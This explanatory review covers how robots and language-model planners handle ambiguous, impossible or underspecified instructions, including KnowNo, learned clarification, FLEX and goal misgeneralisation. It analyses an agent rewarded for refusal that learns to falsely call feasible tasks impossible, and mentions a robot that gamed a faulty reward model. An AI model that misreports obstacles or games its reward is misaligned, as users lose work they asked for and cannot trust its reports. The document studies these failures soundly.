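Suppose moving the wrong cup causes Ana 10 units of annoyance and a question causes 1. If the robot uses only the words, the expected annoyance from guessing is 0.33 × 10 = 3.3, so it should ask. If it also considers the hot water, the expected annoyance is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so it should go ahead. If the clean cup were a fragile heirloom and a mistake caused 50 units, the expected annoyance would be 0.08 × 50 = 4, so the robot should ask even when it is 92% sure.

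### Deciding when to ask

This rule works only if *p* is reliable, and language models can be confident about wrong answers. Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, doesn't rely on accurate confidence. It uses a pretrained language model as a planner, without further training, and a separate controller carries out the chosen step.

In KnowNo, a language-model planner receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The planner then chooses a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If only one option is plausible by this measure, the robot carries it out. If several are, the robot asks a person to choose among them.

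A technique called conformal prediction sets the threshold for "plausible". The researchers collect N example scenarios in which they know the correct option, and calculate 1 − f(correct option) for each one. This number is large when the model had little confidence in the correct answer. If the user accepts a failure rate of ε, then

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of these N numbers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In a new scenario, every option with f ≥ 1 − q̂ goes into the set of plausible options.

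Suppose we have nine examples, and the model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Ana now says "put the cup by the sink", and the planner produces four options (ignoring the fifth for simplicity):

- A: move the used cup, 0.46
- B: move the clean cup, 0.34
- C: move the measuring cup, 0.15
- D: move the bowl, 0.05

For a success rate of 80%, we need the eighth smallest value of 1 − f, which is 0.70. The threshold is therefore 0.30, and the robot asks whether Ana means the used cup or the clean one. Other targets lead to different behaviour:

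| Target success rate | Threshold | Plausible options | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | A | moves the used cup |
| 80% | 0.30 | A, B | asks about two cups |
| 90% | 0.10 | A, B, C | asks about three cups |

The correct option is guaranteed to be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds because a new scenario drawn from the same source as the N examples is equally likely to take any rank when all N + 1 scenarios are ordered by the model's confidence in the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

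This becomes a guarantee about the robot's success only if new requests come from the same distribution as the examples, the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly, and the controller can carry out the chosen step. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could reach 85% overall by getting every routine request right while failing at most of the unusual ones.

With nine examples, the rate achieved could also differ a lot from the target, depending on which examples we happened to collect. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the threshold so the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible example sets. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence at any step, so one threshold covers the whole task.

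KnowNo was tested on real robots in two settings. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Chose correct plan | Completed task | Asked for help | Correct plan without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | in 92% of trials | 41% |
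| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | in 67% of trials | 62% |

The robots met the targets for choosing a plan, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The robots also asked for help often, though the researchers had deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use might ask less. A simpler method adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. It asked for help in 81% of kitchen trials to match KnowNo's share of correct plans. When the researchers replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

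The planner may also be confident in an option that the robot can't carry out. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, therefore combines the language model's confidence in each action with an estimate of whether the action is feasible.

### Learning to ask from reward

KnowNo leaves the planner unchanged and adds a rule for when to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent to search, act and ask. In their simulated homes, a user might say "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" while wanting one particular green cup. The agent sees only what its camera shows, so it first has to find out how many cups there are.

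At each step, the agent either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, or asks a yes/no question about an object's appearance, location or size. Its reward is

r_t = r₁·[task completed] + r₂·[subgoal reached] + r₃·[useful question] − r₄·[question over budget] − r₅

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty for every step. A language model with full information about the home and the wanted object identifies in advance which subgoals and questions would be useful. If four cups are on one table, for example, it is useful to ask about colour but not whether the cup is on the table.

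The table compares this agent with versions of it trained on simpler rewards, an agent trained by imitation, and GPT-4o. GPT-4o received camera images and instructions but no extra training. "Harder ambiguities" are tasks in new homes that require more questions than the training tasks did. The question ratio is the number of questions the agent asked divided by the minimum needed.

| Agent | Success, new homes | Question ratio | Success, harder ambiguities | Question ratio |
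|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Reward for subgoals, not questions | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Reward for final success only | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |

The agent rewarded only for final success never learned to ask questions. To earn its first reward, it had to find the cups, ask the right questions and fetch the right cup. Hermann and colleagues' early agents similarly had to find the right object before learning any words. The imitation agent learned from about 40,000 successful examples generated by a program and a language model. On the harder tasks it asked too few questions, which may partly explain why it failed so often.

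The best agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary. Ramrakhya and colleagues also calculated a stricter score:

score = success / (1 + |relevant questions − minimum needed| + irrelevant questions)

Any missing, surplus or irrelevant question at least halves the score for that episode. In new homes the agent averaged 63.2% on this measure, so it must have asked exactly the right questions in at least four in ten of its successful episodes. Agents trained with larger question budgets succeeded more often, and agents trained to do the task without asking performed close to chance.

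These are the clearest figures for learned clarification, but the agent's skills always work as intended, so it doesn't have to learn to control an arm. Every task also needs at least one question, so the results don't show whether the agent would act without asking when the instruction is clear. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) criticises earlier systems for relying on high-level commands such as "MoveRight", and presents an agent that detects ambiguity and starts a dialogue before acting.

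Detecting ambiguity may be harder than phrasing a clarifying question. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands, but it leaves tests on moving robots to future work. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) treats declining to answer as the step before clarification, because an agent must recognise that it lacks evidence before it can ask for more.

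*SIMA 2* reports that its agent can ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but doesn't report how often it does so or whether the questions help. The closest demonstration is a game of 21 questions, in which SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro together explored a virtual world and asked a user questions to identify an object. This shows that the combined agent can choose useful questions and use the answers. But the game required it to ask questions, so the demonstration doesn't test whether it would notice an ambiguous instruction.

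Asking which cup Ana means would also not reveal conditions she left unsaid, such as keeping the coffee away from her laptop.

### Requests that can't be carried out

If there is no cup in the kitchen, the robot can't give Ana what she asked for by guessing or by choosing among the available objects. The request has a false premise, and the robot should tell her there is no cup or suggest an alternative.

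When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing named in the instruction, the robot grasped at empty air. They conclude that the policy doesn't check that an object exists before trying to grasp it. This is a single illustrated case with no failure rate, but it fits their other results. When they moved an object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding, and π0.5 succeeded only up to about 0.4 units. An arm that returns to a remembered position would fail in both situations.

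*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) studies such failures more systematically. It records how a VLA performs a task under normal conditions, then makes one of the task's premises false and compares the VLA's movements in the two cases. Even when they failed the task, the policies often kept approaching the original target, and their early movements closely resembled the normal ones. Telling the policies to check the premises didn't consistently help, which suggests that adding "if there is one" to the instruction isn't enough to fix the problem.

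An object that an agent can't see may be missing or just out of view. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *VLN-NF* with navigation tasks in which the target is absent from the room named in the instruction. The agent has to reach the room, search it and then report "NOT-FOUND". The scoring covers all three parts, so an agent can't do well by giving up before it searches. The other methods they tested often searched too little and stopped too early. Their own system, which combines a trained navigator with language and vision models that direct the search inside the room, scored highest.

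Bayes' rule shows why the search matters. Suppose Ana is right nine times in ten when she mentions a cup, and the cup could be anywhere in the room with equal probability. If the robot has searched a fraction *s* of the room without seeing it, and would have recognised it, then

P(no cup | not seen) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9·(1 − s))

After the robot has searched half the room without finding a cup, the probability that there is no cup is only 18%. After it has searched 95% of the room, the probability is 69%, which may be enough to justify telling Ana, though the robot should also say that it hasn't looked everywhere.

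### Why feasible demonstrations don't teach refusal

An ordinary demonstration shows someone carrying out an instruction, and imitation learning trains the policy only on the pairs of scene and instruction in these demonstrations. Suppose two policies behave identically whenever the task is possible, but when told to pick up a missing cup, one stops and reports the problem while the other grasps at the air. Both have the same training loss, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer the first.

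An action expert such as π0.5's can make the problem worse because it produces movements for any sentence, including nonsense. The policy can stay still, but it has to learn when to do so, and successful demonstrations rarely show someone declining to begin. This may also help explain why π0.5 nearly always carried out the task even when Grant and colleagues told it not to. A policy with no text output also can't tell Ana that there is no cup, although its pretrained backbone may be able to write that sentence.

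One remedy is to train agents on impossible requests paired with suitable replies. Instruct-Verify-and-Act, a 2025 method, was designed to detect and correct false premises. *ConflictVLA-Bench* describes such work, in which a VLA learned to give a clarification or correction before acting. KnowNo takes a simpler approach, letting its planner choose "an option not listed here" and leave the decision to a person.

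Reinforcement learning also doesn't teach an agent to refuse if every training task is possible or if the agent earns reward only for completing tasks. The SIMA 2 team removed tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit, which makes practice more efficient but also removes chances to learn to refuse.

Adding impossible tasks and rewarding refusal creates a different problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 for completing a possible task or refusing an impossible one, and 0 otherwise. If it thinks the task is impossible with probability *q*, and it completes possible tasks with probability *p*, then refusing pays better when

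q > p · (1 − q), or equivalently q > p / (1 + p)

An agent that completes 60% of possible tasks should refuse when *q* is above 37.5%, while one that completes only 20% should refuse when *q* is above 17%. The less capable agent therefore learns to call more tasks impossible, including some that are merely too hard for it. The robot might tell Ana that there is no milk when it has trouble opening the fridge. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on whether the robot's stated reason is true.

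## Where does behaviour depart from what the user meant?

A robot can put Ana's cup by the sink, as she asked, and still do something she didn't want. Even when an instruction is clear and feasible, things can go wrong in several places:

| What goes wrong | In Ana's kitchen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The robot disregards the manner she asked for | She says to go behind the laptop, and it goes over it | training that links such words to movement |
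| It misses a condition she left unsaid | It spills coffee on her keyboard | knowledge of what people usually want |
| It infers a condition she doesn't have | It keeps the cup away from everything metal, including the sink | a way to see and correct the inferred rule |
| Its learned goal matched hers only in training | She asks for the plate, and it moves the cup as in every recording | training in which the two goals come apart |

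A faulty reward model can also be the cause, as with the robot that learned to hover over the sink.

### Instructions about manner

If Ana adds "and go behind the laptop", she gives what Park and colleagues call a How-level instruction. When such a sentence is accurate, it carries information about the right action that the image and the task don't already provide:

I(action; how | image, task) > 0

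A policy that uses its instruction should succeed more often with the instruction than without it, or at least no less often. Park and colleagues tested this on five vision-language-action models trained by imitation (π0, InternVLA-M1, QwenGR00T, InstructVLA and LangForce), using simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The last two are designed to follow instructions more closely.

In the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched a video of each failed attempt and wrote a sentence or two of advice, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. Of the 50 pieces of advice the researchers checked, 44 identified the real cause of the failure. The researchers then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position. One rerun used different random noise and no advice. The others kept the original noise and added the advice, a reversed version of it (left for right, say),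 or a neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction and succeed.

In the second test, a smaller vision-language model monitored the robot and gave it new guidance every eight steps. This setup resembles the planners and controllers described earlier, except that the guidance is free-form.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training labels were the problem. In BridgeDataV2, one sentence usually covers a whole recording. The sentence stays the same while the arm descends, grips, lifts and carries, so it can't explain those changes in movement. The policy can learn the movements from the images and use the sentence only to identify the task. To test this, the researchers kept the recorded movements unchanged and had a language model write a separate sentence for each segment, 272,662 in all. They retrained the five models with these sentences added, and trained control versions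 on the original labels alone.

The table pools the five models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of failed attempts that succeeded when rerun.

| Models | Another try | Advice | Reversed advice | Neutral sentence | Moved in advised direction | Effect of constant guidance on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 19.7 | 53.5% | −14.6 points |
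| Retrained, one label per recording | 13.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 52.7% | −13.1 points |
| Retrained, label for each segment | 14.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 84.4% | −2.0 points |

With the original models, repeating the instruction would have worked better than explaining the mistake. Correct advice did little better than reversed advice. Adding a neutral sentence did almost no harm, so the content of the advice must have disrupted these models more than the extra length did. But after retraining on the original labels, any added sentence lowered the chance of recovery. The constant guidance may also have contained errors, since it came from a fairly small model. When that model gave guidance only after detecting a failure, average success barely changed, from 66.8% to 65.5%.

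Park and colleagues tested whether the arm did what the words described by comparing its path under the advice with its path under the reversed advice. By chance, the arm would go further in the advised direction on the first path about half the time. The original models were close to that rate, while the models with segment labels reached 84.4%. Their median difference was 1.7 cm, compared with 0.15 cm for the controls. Yet advice rescued slightly fewer attempts than trying again did.

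One explanation is that success in these tasks rarely depends on how the robot does them. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark whose instructions contain conditions that the robot can't see in the image. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies the open side. Across all versions of the five models, 52 attempts got the carrot onto the plate, and the gripper passed over the barrier in all of them. In two other tasks, the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. Even the models with segment labels followed the instruction in only 35% and 44% of their successful attempts, respectively, where chance would give 50%.

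The experiment partly supports the hypothesis that one label per recording teaches a model what to do but not how to do it. Better labels taught the models directions, which 83.5% of the new sentences mentioned, but not object parts or which side to approach from, which the sentences rarely mentioned. The new labels differed from the old ones in timing as well as content, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It covered only short tasks on one type of robot arm, and longer tasks could give different results.

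### Conditions nobody mentions

Ana didn't tell the robot to keep her coffee away from the laptop, and nobody could list every such condition in advance. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints like this, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. Their ASIMOV benchmark pairs situations with instructions and tests whether a model recognises the undesirable ones. With written rules in its prompt, the best model agreed with the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time.

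Models are better at recognising a danger in a written description than at judging how an action would affect it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the benchmark, based on hospital injury reports and robots' physical limits. Given a written scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best model correctly judged how a proposed action would affect that risk only 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate.

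The models did badly even when the researchers stated the constraint. The researchers might tell a model that a robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, then ask it to point to objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. Across the models tested, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the stated limit, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may do better. No robot moved in these tests, so they measure knowledge that a robot could use, not whether it would use it. A VLA trained to reproduce demonstrations has no separate step for consulting such knowledge.

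In current systems, a planner can decide whether to refuse an action or ask for help. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside Gemini Robotics 2. It tests whether an embodied reasoning agent refuses unsafe vision-language-action (VLA) actions and requests human help when uncertain. Based on its own evaluation, the company calls Gemini Robotics-ER 2 its safest robotics model to date.

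A robot may be right to refuse an instruction even when it could do exactly what the user said. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, gives the example of a robot correctly following an instruction to hand a knife to a baby. This would count as a completed task in an ordinary success rate.

Even an instruction to stop has unstated conditions. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a robot that must not put a wine bottle on a rack. It could comply by continuing to hold the bottle or by dropping it, but nobody wants it to drop the bottle. Its method, SAFI, trains the policy both to suppress the prohibited movement and to produce a suitable fallback movement.

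### From the laptop to the phone

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, starts with a case much like Ana's. A robot is carrying coffee across a table, and its user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" Their system, FLEX, tries to infer that the robot should also stay away from her phone.

FLEX isn't a VLA. It scores each possible path τ by a weighted sum of features φ, such as the arm's distance from the laptop:

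R(τ) = θ₁·φ₁(τ) + θ₂·φ₂(τ) + …

It estimates the weights θ from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then takes the path with the highest score. If no feature measures the distance to the phone, no set of weights can make the robot avoid it. FLEX therefore uses the user's corrections to edit the list of features, in three steps:

- **Add.** GPT-4o checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
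- **Generalise.** GPT-4o works out the purpose behind the correction and broadens the features to match, for example from "laptop" to "electronic devices".
- **Mask.** GPT-4o judges whether the robot still needs each feature and removes those it doesn't, such as distance to a bowl.

The first tests of FLEX used small grid worlds. In one, the user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot should also avoid a kettle but ignore the fridge. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. When a correction required all three edits, FLEX averaged 0.99, while ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features, averaged 0.69. ALGAE was bound to score lower because the scenario was designed to need edits it can't make. GPT-4o, which rewrote the whole list in one go, is a more informative comparison and scored 0.78.

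In the user study, 12 people typed corrections to a simulated arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Each person tried FLEX, ALGAE and a method that only removes features from a long initial list. FLEX had the highest average rating on all five measures. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant for understanding the user's intent, but not for ease of use or collaboration.

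The researchers chose the preference for each task and showed participants the path to aim for. The study therefore shows that FLEX can recover a conventional preference from ordinary wording, but not that it can infer what a particular person wants. Participants also never corrected a physical robot while it was moving. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended preferences.

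FLEX also received a text description of each scene that already labelled the laptop and phone as "electronic". A robot in Ana's kitchen would have to recognise the objects and work out their relevant properties itself. OKDiario's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café* reports that an update takes about five seconds, which is fast enough to plan the next trip across the table but too slow to save a tipping cup.

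### When the inferred rule is wrong

The researchers also ran each of FLEX's steps separately 105 times. Adding produced the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, a correction would get through all three steps without an error about 83% of the time. The effect on the robot's path depends on which error occurs. In the grid worlds, failing to remove an irrelevant feature lowered ALGAE's performance by only 0.05, but failing to generalise lowered it by 0.41.

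A wrong rule can also produce the right behaviour for a while. The scene description labels both the laptop and the phone "metal" as well as "electronic". If GPT-4o had generalised to "metal", the arm would still have avoided both devices, and the user would have had no reason to complain. With the same rule in Ana's kitchen, the robot would keep the cup away from a steel sink but could carry it over a plastic tablet.

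The researchers included a similar trap in their five-stage sequence of corrections. At the fourth stage, the phone is so close to the laptop that a robot trying to avoid only the laptop also avoids the phone, and the user approves. When the laptop is removed at the fifth stage, the robot carries coffee over the phone, and the user has to correct it again.

The user can also be wrong about what matters. At the first stage, she tells the robot to go near the bowl. Two stages later, the bowl is beside the laptop, and the robot, still following that instruction, moves the coffee towards them until she tells it to ignore the bowl. Masking lets her undo the mistake, but only after she notices its effects.

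*GIFT* (2026), which infers intent from demonstrations, reports that language models can vary unpredictably in how broadly they interpret that intent. The system doesn't abstain when it is uncertain. FLEX relies on common sense to infer intent, so it fails when a preference is personal or unusual. It also uses a correction only to decide which features matter, so if a user tells it to stay "even further away" from a laptop, it doesn't increase the weight on that distance.

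### Is fetching the old object a misgeneralised goal?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by reward to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a platform game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles skilfully along the way.

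The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes this case from the hovering robot, whose judge rewarded the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers other kinds of learning, including imitation. Roughly, the system must meet three conditions:

- its behaviour achieves the intended goal in training;
- in the new situation, it has the abilities needed for the intended goal, in the sense that a little extra training would be enough;
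- its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal.

A robot that always fetched the ketchup in training and still fetches it when Ana asks for the milk meets the first condition. Several policies behaved this way in most trials with a replaced target. π0.5 probably meets the second condition, since its success with new targets rose sharply once the familiar object was removed, and a couple of extra demonstrations also helped a lot.

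The third condition is harder to judge because the robot may have learned either to seek ketchup or to repeat a movement that used to end at the ketchup. In an unchanged scene, both lead to the same bottle, so even a very high rate of fetching the old object can't distinguish them. Moving the bottle can, because a robot that seeks ketchup will go to the bottle's new location, while one that repeats the movement will return to the old one.

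The available evidence mostly suggests that policies are acting from habit when they depart from what the user meant. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and *LIBERO-PRO*, policies usually went back to the requested object's old location after researchers had moved or removed the object. An agent pursuing that object would not do this.

"Habit" is a better word than "goal" for an arm that returns to a remembered position. Closing the gripper at a certain point in space might count as these policies' goal under Shah's definition, but then so would nearly any fixed movement. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it compares two explanations of the behaviour: an agent acting to gain some reward, and a "device" that maps inputs to outputs without pursuing anything. π0.5 is a less clear case because it sometimes followed the object.

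The distinction affects what developers should change. Suppose they record people fetching ketchup from a hundred different places, but never fetching anything else. The robot can no longer succeed by repeating one movement, so it may learn to find ketchup anywhere. If it does, it will competently fetch the ketchup when Ana asks for milk, even in a rearranged kitchen. Varying the layout without varying the task could turn a habit into a true case of goal misgeneralisation, so developers need recordings that vary both.

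### How much should a robot read into a request?

Nathan Dennler, one of FLEX's developers, argues that people naturally mean more than they say, while robots need careful explanations that take time and effort. Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender la intención detrás de una orden* (2026) also quotes him as saying consumers can't be expected to learn the mathematics that robots use to plan their paths. If Ana had to mention the laptop, phone and tablet every time she wanted a cup moved, she might prefer to move it herself.

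But a robot that reads more into Ana's words also makes more decisions for her. With FLEX, GPT-4o infers the purpose of her warning about the laptop and which other objects it covers. Its answer reflects what people usually want, so it is most likely to be wrong for someone whose wishes are unusual. A robot that follows her words literally will make many mistakes that a considerate person would avoid, but Ana can predict them from what she said. She may not notice a rule that GPT-4o has added until it changes something she cares about.

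Much depends on what the robot does with its inference. Let *p* be the probability that Ana wants the extra rule, H the harm it prevents if she does, and B the bother it causes if she doesn't. Applying the rule without asking is worthwhile when

p · H > (1 − p) · B, or equivalently p > B / (H + B)

Going round the phone is a small detour. With H = 5 and B = 1, the robot should take it if *p* is above 17%. Leaving the cup on the table until the coffee has cooled would delay what she asked for. If that raises B to 20, *p* must be above 80%. This favours adding small precautions freely, but asking before changing or refusing the task unless the danger is serious, as with the knife and the baby.

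The formula doesn't determine who chooses H and B. If the robot's developer sets them, Ana may end up with a robot that is too cautious or too careless for her. Sermanet and colleagues decline to propose one set of rules for all robots because legal and cultural settings differ, and they favour written rules that people can read and change. FLEX's list of features can be read and changed in a similar way. Ana could find and delete the entry "avoid electronics", but she would have no comparable entry to edit in a VLA that had learned the same preference from demonstrations.
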